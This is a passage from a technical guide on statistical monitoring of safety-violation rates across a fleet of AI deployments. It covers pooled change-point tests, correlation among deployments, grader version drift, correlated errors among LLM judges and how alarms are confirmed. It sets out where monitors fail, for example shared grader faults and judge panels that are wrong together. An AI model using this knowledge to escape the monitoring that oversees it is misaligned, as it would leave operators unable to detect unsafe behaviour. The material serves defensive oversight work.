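Sixty-five of the 77 components showed no break when tested separately. Nine of the other 12 broke right at the start of monitoring. With 77 tests at the 5% level, about four false alarms would be expected by chance. The overall index showed no break, but the maximum detector raised an alarm in December 2003.

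The government switched its inflation target to a different index that same month. Groen and colleagues thought the match was too exact for the new target to be a plausible cause, and noted that house and energy prices were also moving sharply in this period. The date of the alarm also depended on which data they used to fit the filter. They had used the whole sample, including years that an analyst in 2003 could not have seen. When they used only data from before monitoring began, the alarm moved to October 2005, 22 months later.

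Data up to August 2007 gave the alarm limited support. Average inflation in the overall index was an estimated 1.9 percentage points higher after October 2005, with a standard error of 1.0. In the index without mortgage interest, which had been the official target until 2003, the estimated rise was 0.6 points and could easily have been due to chance. Groen and colleagues warn that breaks in different components can cancel out, and that their detector doesn't measure the size of a break.

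The 22 months matter when testing a monitoring scheme on past AI incidents. Baselines, filters and correlations have to come from data available before monitoring started, or the scheme will seem to give earlier warning than it could have.

### Multiplying the evidence

Combining weak evidence across deployments can work much better for detecting a uniform rise. If the deployments are independent, the likelihood ratio for the whole fleet is the product of the 40 individual ratios. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, this product depends only on the fleet's total violations. A day with the normal 400 violations multiplies this ratio by 0.15, and a day with 440 multiplies it by about 7.

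The operator can put this daily ratio into the usual CUSUM or SR statistic. A single test for the whole fleet needs no correction for the number of series, so the threshold for a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year is 7,300. After the rise, log evidence grows by 0.049 a day in each deployment, or 1.96 a day across the fleet. The first-order delay is

8.9 ÷ 1.96 = 4.5 days.

That is about 5 days, compared with about 257 days for a typical deployment under separately corrected tests. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of pooling, because the first of 40 independent deployments to cross its own limit would probably do so within two to four months. The pooled test is still many times faster.

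Pooling also makes the test more sensitive to errors in the baseline. Suppose the fleet's normal rate is really 1.01%, which is within one standard error of a two-week estimate. The fleet's daily ratio then has an expected value of about 1.5 instead of 1, and the 5% guarantee fails. The safer test, which counts every rate up to an upper confidence limit as normal, works for the fleet because that limit is only 1.026%. If half the error budget is reserved for error in the baseline estimate, detection takes about 9 days. For a single deployment, the same precaution made a rise to 1.1% undetectable.

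The product's more serious weakness is that it relies on independence. Suppose two series each have a daily ratio of 2 with probability one-third and 0.5 with probability two-thirds, so each ratio has an expected value of 1. If the series are independent, their product also has an expected value of 1. If they always move together, the product is 4 with probability one-third and 0.25 with probability two-thirds, and its expected value is 1.5. Over ten days the expected value compounds to about 58, so a threshold that assumes an expected value of 1 no longer limits false alarms. Deployments rarely move exactly together, but a news event or a change in a shared grader can cause a weaker form of the same problem.

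### Averaging the evidence

The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, no matter how the series depend on one another. Dandapanthula and Ramdas use this to construct a global alarm, which is raised when the sum of the e-detectors for all K series reaches K/α. For the 40 deployments, the sum must reach 292,000, so the average must reach 7,300. Each e-detector must still be valid for an operator who can see all the series.

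This safety makes detection slower. If all 40 deployments rise to 1.1%, the average of their e-detectors reaches 7,300 after about 180 days, the same time a typical one takes. Forty deployments that agree count as no more evidence than one, because the average must be valid even if they are copies of each other.

On the other hand, the average loses little when few deployments change. If 10 of the 40 rise, each of those 10 has to reach 29,200, which takes about 210 days. If only one rises, it has to reach 292,000, which takes 257 days. The average therefore never raises an alarm later than the Bonferroni rule.

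### When only some deployments change

The product assumes that every deployment has changed, and it can fail badly when that is wrong. Suppose 10 of the 40 deployments rise to 1.1%. Together they add 0.49 a day to the log evidence, but the 30 normal deployments subtract 1.42. The total falls by about 0.93 a day, so the alarm will probably never sound, even though a quarter of the fleet has become less safe. The product rises only if at least about half the fleet changes. With 30 changed deployments, the alarm takes about 9 days.

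An operator who knew which 10 deployments to watch could multiply only their ratios and detect the rise in about 18 days. Operators can sometimes come close to this. Suppose the fleet runs on four models with 10 deployments each. The operator can calculate one product per model and split the error budget equally among the four, which raises the threshold for each to 29,200. Detecting a fault in one model then takes about 21 days, and the operator can tell from the alarm which model's deployments are affected.

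Other faults don't follow a known grouping. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, developed a mixture statistic for changes that affect an unknown subset of series. The operator chooses p₀, an assumed fraction of changed series. For a given starting date, each series has a log likelihood ratio ℓ, and the statistic adds up

log(1 − p₀ + p₀ × e^ℓ)

over all series. It then takes the largest sum over all recent starting dates. Statisticians call this search over dates a scan.

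With p₀ = 0.25, the formula prevents any series from subtracting more than 0.29 from the pooled total, however strongly its data suggest that it is normal. A series with strong evidence of a change keeps most of its weight. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 contributes 5.5, compared with 6.9 without the mixture.

If the series are independent and the size of the change is specified, the mixture is also a valid measure of evidence, because each series' term, before the logarithm is taken, has an expected value of one when nothing has changed. The threshold for the fleet is again 7,300. Xie and Siegmund suggest roughly approximating the delay by the time at which the statistic's expected value reaches the threshold. The table uses this approximation for the mixture and the usual first-order estimates for the other methods.

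| Method | Needs independence | All 40 rise to 1.1% | 10 of 40 rise | 1 of 40 rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Yes | 5 days | Probably never | Probably never |
| Mixture with p₀ = 0.25 | Yes | 9 days | 40 days | 440 days |
| Average of e-detectors | No | 180 days | 210 days | 257 days |
| Separate tests with Bonferroni limits | No | 257 days | 257 days | 257 days |

The mixture takes longer than the 18 days needed when the group is known, because the 10 changed deployments are not identified in advance. It is still much faster than any method that doesn't assume independence. It is a poor way to detect a small rise in one deployment, because the other 39 together subtract more than 11 from the log evidence.

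The choice of p₀ makes only a modest difference. With 100 series of which 30 changed, Xie and Siegmund's statistic took an average of 3.2 observations to detect the change with p₀ = 0.3 and 3.6 with p₀ = 0.1. They found that setting p₀ somewhat too high seemed to do less harm than setting it too low.

An operator can also run two versions of the mixture procedure at once, each with a different p₀. For 400 series, Xie and Siegmund compared a single mixture with p₀ = 0.1 against a pair with p₀ = 0.02 and 0.33, giving each member of the pair half the allowed chance of a false alarm. When one series changed by 1.5 standard deviations, the pair cut the average delay from 23.3 observations to 17.8. When 40% of the series changed by a fifth of a standard deviation, it cut the delay from 14.4 to 12.3. The two versions often raise false alarms together, so their combined chance of a false alarm is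 less than the sum of the two halves.

Averaging the product and the mixture also works, as it does with tests for different violation rates. It delays the alarm by less than half a day if violation rates rise in all 40 deployments and by a day or two if they rise in 10.

### Sums of CUSUMs and Chan's method

The product and the mixture both assume that all affected series change on the same date. Mei (2010), in *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams*, proposed a simpler statistic that drops this assumption. It adds up the logarithms of the series' CUSUMs, each calculated separately and never allowed to fall below zero, so each series can have its own starting date. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying evidence, so Mei's method combines series as the product does. Mei showed that for independent series, when false alarms are very rare, the sum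 has close to the shortest possible delay for every combination of changed series.

The sum is also easy to update each day. But a CUSUM is never negative, even when its deployment hasn't changed, so 39 normal deployments add a fluctuating background that can hide one bad deployment.

Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, looked for a statistic that works well however many series change. The idea starts from how many unchanged series reach a high value by chance. That number fluctuates, so an excess of high values is visible only if it is larger than the fluctuation. Chan chose a score that is most sensitive to the smallest visible excess. For each series, z is the standardised total over a recent window, set to zero if negative, and the method adds up

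log(1 + p₀ × (0.83 × e^(z²/4) − 1)).

When Xie and Siegmund's mixture estimates the size of the change from the data, it uses z²/2, where Chan's score uses z²/4. Chan's score therefore gives less weight to a few extreme series and more to many moderately high ones.

The table shows average delays from simulations by Chan and by Xie and Siegmund, with 100 independent series, changes of one standard deviation and an ARL of about 5,000 observations. Both adaptive methods use p₀ = 0.1. The second row is for a version of the product that ignores series with negative evidence.

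| Method | 1 changed | 5 changed | 10 changed | 30 changed | 100 changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single series | 25.5 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Product without negative evidence | 82.0 | 15.5 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum of CUSUMs | 53.2 | 15.7 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Xie–Siegmund mixture | 31.6 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Chan's score | 26.8 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The maximum is fastest when one series changes, but slower than every adaptive or additive method once ten do. Chan's score is close to the best in every column. The differences grow with the number of series. With one changed series among 10,000, the sum of CUSUMs took 246.5 observations to detect the change, compared with 32.7 for the maximum and 37.7 for Chan's score.

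Chan also describes how the shortest possible delay depends on the number of changed series. When that number is below roughly the logarithm of the ARL, the delay is inversely proportional to it. Above that point, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the total number of series. Once the number of changed series exceeds roughly √(number of series × log ARL), the first observation after the change is enough. For 40 deployments and an ARL of 7,300 days, these boundaries would fall at about 9 and 19 deployments. But the theory is for very large sets of series and changes of a fixed size, so it doesn't guarantee that a rise to 1.1% would be detected within one day.

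Shared faults may reach deployments on different dates, for example when an organisation updates one product after another. Chan also simulated staggered changes, and the sum of CUSUMs was not clearly faster than the other methods, even though it tolerates different dates. It took 20.7 observations to detect changes of half a standard deviation, about the same as the best of the other methods. For changes of 1.3 standard deviations, it took 10.0, compared with about 8 for Chan's score. Chan also applied a similar score to each CUSUM before adding them up. This keeps the simple daily update, and it halved the delay when only one of 100 series changed.

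A decline can also be gradual. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) extends the mixture to changes that grow steadily after they begin, at an unknown rate and in an unknown subset of series. This may suit a filter that slowly loses accuracy better than a test for a sudden jump would. *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (Liu, Zhang and Mei, 2016) presents methods for cases where only a few series change. These methods run a local test on each series and shrink the weaker results before adding them up.

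### A comparison at the same average run length

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared global alarms with identification on 50 series. For the global alarms, they used the sum of CUSUMs, the mixture and a version of Chan's method. Every method had a target ARL of 1,000 observations. The table shows results for a change of 0.4 standard deviations, close to the fleet example's shift of a third of a standard deviation.

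| Method | Delay with 5 changed | Delay with 25 changed | Chance of an alarm in the 100 observations before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of CUSUMs | 37 | 8 | 3.3% |
| Xie–Siegmund mixture | 34 | 9 | 9.2% |
| Chan's method | 44 | 9 | 9.2% |
| e-d-BH | 44 | 27 | 2.6% |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 44 | 28 | 2.6% |

When half the series changed, all three global methods were about three times as fast as the naming rules. When a tenth changed, Chan's method was no faster than the naming rules, and the other two were only slightly faster. Chan's method was set up for changes of one standard deviation, while the sum of CUSUMs and the naming rules used the true size. With changes of 0.75 standard deviations in 5 series, Chan's method and the mixture were the fastest, each taking about 11 observations to detect a change, compared with 16 for the naming rules.

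The methods had similar average waits for a false alarm (ARLs), but the last column shows that the mixture and Chan's method were more than three times as likely as e-d-BH to raise one early, so the ARL alone is not enough to compare them. If the series are independent, the threshold of 7,300 directly limits the chance of a false alarm within a year for the product and the mixture.

### Why naming a deployment takes longer

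On the fifth day after the fleet-wide rise, the product reaches its threshold, but a typical deployment's own data are only about 1.3 times as likely under the higher rate as under the normal rate. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove a limit on how much the fleet's combined evidence can help an operator identify individual deployments sooner.

They compare a situation in which the rate has risen to 1.1% in all 40 deployments with one in which it has risen in all but the medical assistant. If the deployments are independent, the data from the other 39 look the same in both cases. Only the medical assistant's conversations can distinguish the two, and they add just 0.049 a day to the log evidence. A rule that flagged the medical assistant on day 5 would do so almost as often when its rate had not risen.

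For normally distributed data and very strict error limits, every rule with an EOP limit of α on the FDR has a worst-case average delay of at least about ln(1/α) divided by the daily gain. In the example, that is 8.9 ÷ 0.049, or about 180 days. Both e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni come close to this minimum when α is very small, so a better statistic can't remove most of the delay.

Knowledge from outside the series can help identify which deployments have declined. If all 40 deployments run the same model and the operator is willing to assume that a fault in it affects all of them or none, the global alarm applies to the whole fleet. The data can't confirm that assumption by day 5, and it may be wrong. More data per deployment also helps. For example, grading 10,000 conversations a day from the medical assistant instead of 1,000 cuts its first-order delay from about 180 days to 18.

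### Dividing the budget between the two alarms

An organisation that wants both an early global alarm and a reliable list of changed deployments must split its 5% error budget between them. As with the Bonferroni correction, the two shares only have to add up to 5%, even if the tests depend on each other. The table shows first-order delays for the rise to 1.1% in all 40 deployments, using the product for the global alarm and e-d-Bonferroni to identify the changed deployments.

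| Budget for the global alarm | Budget for naming | Global alarm | A typical deployment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.9 days | 271 days |
| 1.0% | 4.0% | 5.4 days | 262 days |
| 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.7 days | 259 days |

The global alarm should get the smaller share. Cutting its budget from 2.5% to 0.5% delays it by less than a day, because evidence from the whole fleet accumulates fast, while the larger share for naming saves 12 days. A mixture that has to detect changes in only 10 deployments accumulates evidence more slowly, and the same cut delays it by several days, so 1% is a reasonable compromise.

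If the global alarm uses the average of the e-detectors, the 5% error budget does not have to be divided between it and e-d-Bonferroni. A false global alarm requires the e-detectors of 40 unchanged deployments to add up to at least 292,000. A false declaration under e-d-Bonferroni requires the e-detector of one unchanged deployment to reach 292,000 by itself. In both cases, the e-detectors of the unchanged deployments add up to at least 292,000, and the chance of that happening within a year is at most 5%. This holds under any dependence for which the e-detectors are valid.

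An organisation that doubts its deployments are independent could split its false-alarm budget, allowing 4% for this pair and 1% for the product. If the deployments aren't independent, the product may exceed its 1% limit, but the pair's 4% limit still holds. The organisation could therefore investigate when the product raises an alarm, and act automatically only on alarms from the pair, which don't rely on independence.

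## Telling a shared decline from a shared measurement fault

The pooled test for the 40 deployments takes about five days to detect a rise in every violation rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. It would raise the same alarm if the systems had not changed and something else had pushed every measured rate up by a tenth of a percentage point. Stricter thresholds only delay this kind of alarm, because the measured rates have risen. An organisation needs other evidence to tell whether its systems have become less safe or only look that way.

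### Why healthy systems move together

The most direct cause is a new version of the grader. An update that raises a shared grader's false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1% adds about 0.1 points to every series, and updates can have much larger effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. In all five pairs, the marks shifted by more than chance could explain, with the largest shift being 133 points on a scale of 1,000. The direction of a shift is hard to predict. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that Qwen 3.6 scored the same research proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5, while Gemma 4 appeared somewhat stricter than Gemma 3.

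Users can also change what they ask. Suppose that 5% of conversations concern a risky topic, and that the systems break a rule in 8% of those conversations and 0.63% of all others. The overall rate is then 1.0%. If a news story raises the topic's share to 6.4%, the overall rate rises to 1.1%, although the systems answer each kind of question exactly as before. Exam periods, holidays and elections could cause similar changes on a recurring schedule.

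Scheduled tests have a similar weakness when someone edits them. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, studied a customer-service agent benchmark after its maintainers had changed the marking criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 stored runs, the result flipped in 77 of them and the models' scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points, although no model had run again.

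### What correlation does to a pooled total

Temporary shared movements also make a pooled total noisier than the separate series suggest. Let r be the correlation between the daily counts of any two deployments, which is 0 if they fluctuate independently and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the fleet's total is the sum of the 40 separate variances plus a contribution from every pair of deployments. If each count has variance σ², the total has variance

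40σ² × (1 + 39r).

The fleet therefore provides only as much evidence as

40 ÷ (1 + 39r)

independent series. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same formula to panels of evaluators. Twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent ones.

The table shows the effect on the example fleet. The false-alarm figures apply to an operator who assumes independence, and the last column applies to one who accounts for the correlation.

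| Correlation r | Effective number of series | Standard deviation of the total, compared with independence | False-alarm chance of a one-day 5% test | Average wait for a false alarm from the pooled CUSUM | Delay for a rise to 1.1%, allowing for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.0 times | 5% | At least 20 years | 4.5 days |
| 0.05 | 14 | 1.7 times | 17% | About 4 months | 13 days |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 3.0 times | 29% | About 2 weeks | 40 days |

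Small shared movements are enough to cause these correlations. If all the true violation rates rise and fall together from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, r is about 0.05. A standard deviation of 0.16 points gives an r of 0.2. Adding deployments helps less and less, because the effective number of independent series cannot exceed 1/r, which is five at r = 0.2, even for a fleet of thousands.

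Pooling is still worthwhile because, even at r = 0.2, the corrected pooled test detects the rise in about 40 days, compared with 257 days for a typical deployment under separate tests.

### Estimating the correlation, or removing it

An operator can estimate r from the baseline by dividing the variance of the fleet's daily total by the sum of the 40 separate variances, which should give about 1 + 39r. Estimating r takes far less data than estimating the full covariance matrix that the maximum detector needs for whitening, but two weeks is still too short. If 14 days of data give an estimate of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.17, so the fleet could be equivalent to as many as 26 independent series or as few as 5. With 60 days, the range narrows to between 19 and 9.

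Even a longer baseline can miss shared changes. Two months may pass without a major news event, which would make the series look more independent than they are. A grader update causes a single lasting jump, so correlations estimated beforehand can't account for it.

Another remedy is to remove the common factor, the movement that the series share, most simply by subtracting the fleet's daily average from each deployment's value. This cancels a grader update that shifts all rates equally, but it also cancels a real decline common to the whole fleet. If all 40 deployments average one extra violation a day, nothing is left after the subtraction. If only 10 do, they keep 0.75 of the extra violation, and the other 30 appear to improve by 0.25. Subtraction can help an operator find deployments that have changed more than the rest, but the operator should keep the original total to detect shared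 declines.

Even sophisticated statistics can't tell a shared decline from a shared measurement fault if they use only the series themselves. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a similar limit for panels of graders, whose scores and disagreements can't reveal an error they all share without an outside reference or further assumptions. *Wrong Together* (2026) gives an example from programs that simulate users. About 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all of them, and adding the same amount to every program's answers left their disagreement unchanged. But a correction based on data from some countries reduced the average error in others from 0.194 to 0.129.

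To tell a decline from a measurement fault, a fleet operator likewise needs a comparison that only one of them would affect.

### Re-grading old conversations

Stored conversations provide a comparison because they never change. If their violation rate under the current grader differs from the earlier rate, the grader has changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a continuous test. The monitor keeps 200 human-scored items, called anchors, and has the current grader re-score one of them for every five new items. One e-process tracks the quality of new items, and a second tracks the gap between the grader's scores and the human scores on the anchors. If the second raises an alarm before the first, or within a set number of items after it, the monitor attributes the change to the grader. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system.

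Li tested this on streams of 1,200 assistant replies, with 60 runs for each condition. When the grader changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after item 300, the monitor identified a grader change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 more items. In a similar experiment on summaries, it did so in 50 of 60 runs. The newer grader was more lenient, so it could not have triggered the main test, which detects only declines in quality. A stricter grading prompt was a harder case because it made healthy replies look worse. With a waiting period of 300 items, the monitor correctly reported a grader change in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and in all 120 on summaries.

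In half of those runs the system had also become worse, but the monitor reported only the grader change, as designed. An operator who gets this result can't conclude that the system is healthy. The next step is to grade both the baseline and the recent conversations with the same grader version and compare them again.

Evidence from the anchors must also accumulate quickly enough. With only 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed an artificial grader shift to the system in 48 of 60 runs on assistant replies, because the main test raised its alarm long before the anchors did.

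Sunkavalli found that re-scoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change required about 100. Rare violations require many more items. If the grader's false-positive rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, re-grading 10,000 harmless conversations should produce about 10 more flags. These are clear evidence of a change if the grader always gives the same answer to the same conversation. But if random variation adds about 50 flags and removes about 50 others each time, the net change has a standard deviation of 10, and the operator would need about 90,000 conversations for the shift to reach three standard deviations. Borderline cases are more likely to reveal a change, so a set with many of them can be smaller.

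However, special test items can exaggerate a shift. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on items that Zhang and Yang selected or built for the purpose, but only 0.11 stricter on the wider pool. Comparing averages can also miss the most serious failure. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote comments specific to each one. Zhang and Yang recommend auditing about 200 gradings, checking first for a collapse like this, then for changes in how items rank, and then for a uniform shift. Adjusting the scores can fix only a uniform shift. If the ranking has changed, the operator has to re-grade the old items, and if the scores have collapsed, the operator shouldn't use the new grader.

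Re-grading can introduce errors. In one case Liu examined, the software misread the format of four files of telecom tasks and rebuilt the test environment without some of its tools. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still printed a result. A sensible precaution is to re-grade the stored conversations with the old grader first and check that the scores match the originals.

People also can't use old conversations to learn how the grader grades a new model's answers. Fiedler found that a grader's accuracy can differ between models, so people still need to check a sample of recent grades.

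### A frozen model on today's prompts

A frozen reference model, whose weights, instructions and software never change, can detect changes in traffic as well as in the grader. The organisation gives it a sample of each day's user prompts and grades its replies along with those of the live systems. If the reference model's violation rate rises with the fleet's, the likely cause is the prompts or the grader. If its rate stays level while the fleet's rises, something in the live systems has probably changed.

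The reference series needs a large sample. With 1,000 prompts a day and a 1% violation rate, the weekly rate has a standard error of 0.12 percentage points, so the operator couldn't tell whether the model was also affected by a fleet-wide rise of 0.1 points. With 10,000 prompts a day, the standard error falls to 0.04 points.

The reference model must use the fleet's grader but should avoid the fleet's other shared parts. If it runs on the same serving stack and a software update makes every model less safe, the reference will worsen too, and the operator may dismiss a real fault as a change in traffic. An old model may also react more strongly than a newer one to the same risky questions. In long conversations, the earlier replies come from the live system, so a change in that system can affect the reference model's answers.

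### Adjusting for what users ask

An operator can correct for a change in traffic by averaging the topics' violation rates, weighted by each topic's share of baseline traffic. In the news example, the rate is still 8% for the risky topic and 0.63% for the rest. Weighting these rates by the original traffic shares of 5% and 95% brings the overall rate back to 1.0%. As with WATCH, the operator should keep testing the raw rate too.

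General checks for shifts in traffic can miss changes of this size. Solozobov notes that financial firms commonly use the population stability index, a measure of how far a distribution has moved, and treat values above 0.2 as significant. The rise in the topic's share from 5% to 6.4% accounts for the whole increase in the violation rate, but it gives an index of only about 0.004.

The adjustment is only as reliable as the topic categories it uses. If users who ask about medicines switch from questions about colds to questions about overdoses, a single medical topic will hide the shift. A new subject has no baseline share, and the model that assigns topics can change. Estimating seasonal patterns takes a year or more of data, by which time the organisation has probably replaced the model being monitored.

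Together, the comparisons can separate three common causes of a fleet-wide rise:

| Cause | Old conversations, re-graded | Frozen model, today's prompts | Rate adjusted for topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader flags more replies | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Users ask riskier questions | Steady | Rises | Steady |
| A shared model or filter gets worse | Steady | Steady | Rises |

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

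A grader from another developer provides a second check. If the fleet's rate rises under one grader and stays level under the other, the grader showing the rise has probably changed. This works even if the two often make the same mistakes, as long as they don't change at the same time. It is much riskier to treat their agreement as proof that a violation is real, because that assumes their errors are nearly independent.

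Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that assumption with nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had also labelled, each model decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

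Larger panels add few effective votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on similar tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts for checking product data provided about 2.6 effective votes. That panel still outperformed each of its members, whereas in Kohli's study the best single model matched or beat the panel.

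Choosing models from different developers offers limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, whoever made them. Each of the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal signals. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share didn't fall.

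Their formula shows why. If two graders have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two graders each wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations, both will wrongly flag the same conversation in 0.01% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 0.40% at Kohli's average correlation. At that correlation, requiring both to agree would reduce false flags by 60%, compared with 99% if their errors were independent.

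Graders of different kinds can make less correlated errors. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) compared a leading language model with a separate auditing tool on 720 replies and found an error correlation of only 0.097. At that correlation, the joint false-positive rate in the example falls to about 0.11%. But accepting a flag from either instrument raised the false-positive rate in that experiment from 0.4% to 25%. For a metric with a true rate of 1%, false positives would then far outnumber true ones.

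Models also share errors on tasks other than judging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors on 568 questions. Average correlations can understate the risk that all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that, on open-ended tasks, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied.

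Kohli's figure of 0.39 is the correlation between two models' errors on the same questions. Deployments normally receive different questions, so their daily violation counts need not be correlated at 0.39. The figure does apply to the counts if an organisation draws new test prompts every day and sends the same ones to every deployment. A batch with many hard prompts then raises all the counts, and 40 deployments with an error correlation of 0.39 would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent series. An organisation can avoid this by giving each deployment its own random prompts, or by repeating one set every day so that the difficulty never changes.

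When metrics are measured on real traffic, the main danger is a shift towards questions that most models handle badly, which could make deployments built on different developers' models worsen together. A simultaneous rise in failure rates across several developers' models is therefore better evidence of a change in traffic, grading or shared software than of several separate model faults.

### Testing whether changes coincide

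Sometimes an operator first needs to know whether two series rose in the same week by chance or because they are connected. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method that astronomers use to check whether two gravitational-wave detectors picked up the same event. The method shifts one series in time relative to the other, which breaks any real connection between them but preserves the patterns within each.

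For two deployments with 90 days of data each, the operator chooses a score, such as the sum of their violations on the same day. The software calculates this score for all 8,100 pairings of a day from one deployment with a day from the other. The p-value is the share of pairings that score at least as high as the day in question. If only 1% do, chance is an unlikely explanation for the coincidence.

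Liang and colleagues prove a limit on this test's false-positive rate when the two series are independent and neither changes its statistical behaviour over time. For a day in the middle of the record, a 5% test gives a false positive at most about 20% of the time, however strongly each series depends on its own past. This factor of four can't be reduced for small thresholds without further assumptions. An operator who wants to guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5% can therefore use a threshold of 1.25%.

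The guarantee disappears near the end of the record, where an operator looking for a new problem needs it. The operator can recover it if the dependence within each series fades quickly, but that takes a lot of data. With 90 days of data and dependence that lasts a week, the bound for a single day adds 31 percentage points (4 × 7/90) to the nominal error rate. Reducing this to 5 points would take about 560 days of data.

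In tests on 100-day stretches of Nvidia and AMD share prices from unrelated dates, raw prices, which drift for long periods, produced far too many false positives on the last day, while daily returns did not. Violation rates may behave like prices after a lasting change. If both series stay high for the last 30 of 90 days, one-ninth of all pairings of a day from one series with a day from the other match two high days, so a real coincidence looks ordinary. It makes more sense to compare week-to-week changes.

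The method covers only two series and analyses a complete record. Liang and colleagues leave open how to control errors when an operator repeats the test as data arrive, so the method suits an investigation after an alarm better than daily monitoring. It also doesn't show why two series moved together, but a careful choice of series can rule out some explanations. For example, if one grader scores half the fleet and an unrelated grader scores the other half, an operator can compare the totals for the two halves, because an update to one grader would not make both totals rise in the same week.

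## Handling alarms and keeping the scheme running

After an alarm, staff check it against new data, find the deployments behind it and look for a component those deployments share. They then decide whether to roll back a change or restrict a product, record what they found and restart the statistics. Mistakes in these steps can undo the error control the thresholds provide.

### Confirming an alarm on new data

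If an unchanged deployment reaches the old daily limit of 16 violations by chance, retesting that day's count will always give a significant result, because only significant counts trigger alarms. The count also overstates the violation rate: on days when an unchanged deployment reaches the limit, it averages about 17 violations, so its rate looks like 1.7% instead of 1.0%. Tests that accumulate evidence have the same bias, since they raise an alarm only when the evidence is above the threshold.

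New data don't have this bias. The operator can start a new likelihood ratio at 1 on the day after the alarm and confirm the alarm if the ratio reaches 20. If the deployment hasn't changed, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The chance that the year's first alarm is false and is then confirmed is therefore at most 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. A real doubling of one deployment's rate is usually confirmed within a day or two, as is a rise to 1.1% across the whole fleet.

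Grading more conversations from the day of the alarm can confirm a fault that has already ended, which data from later days can't do. A deployment that handles a million conversations a day and grades 1,000 has 999,000 left to draw on. Grading 5,000 of these should turn up about 50 violations at the normal rate and 100 at twice that rate, with a standard deviation of 7 to 10, so the result shows whether the original sample was unlucky.

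Neither check can reveal a wrong baseline or a changed grader, because either problem would affect the new data in the same way. Staff still need to re-grade old conversations and run the frozen model.

### Finding the shared part

Dolin and colleagues propose testing clinical AI in an order that also suits a fleet: first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance, and finally whether errors concentrate in particular groups of patients. They regard finding the most affected groups as an open problem, partly because correct labels are scarce.

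An AI operator can group deployments by the parts they use. Suppose the fleet runs on four models and two filters, with five deployments for each combination. After a global alarm, staff grade 5,000 new conversations from every deployment.

| Group | Conversations graded | Violations expected | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | 50,000 | 500 | 550 |
| Filter A | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
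| Filter B | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

All four models look slightly worse, but the whole rise comes from deployments with filter B, where it exceeds six standard deviations. If those deployments had all used the same model, staff couldn't have told from the data whether the model or the filter caused the rise. Staff who compare many groupings also have to divide their error budget among the groupings.

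A rollback can test whether the filter is the cause. Staff can restore the previous filter in a random 10 of the 20 affected deployments and grade 5,000 conversations a day from each deployment. If the filter is the cause, they should find about 500 violations a day in that half and 600 in the other, a gap of about three standard deviations for a single day. Without a comparison group, a rollback after a false alarm will often seem to work, because an unusually high count tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

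### Deciding what to do and recording it

Leaving half the deployments on a suspect filter is reasonable only if the harm is mild. If the violation rate doubles from 1% to 2% in a deployment with a million conversations a day, each day of waiting adds 10,000 violations. Staff can impose an easily reversible restriction, such as switching off a tool, before confirming the alarm. They usually need more evidence before a full rollback, because the older version may lack other safety fixes.

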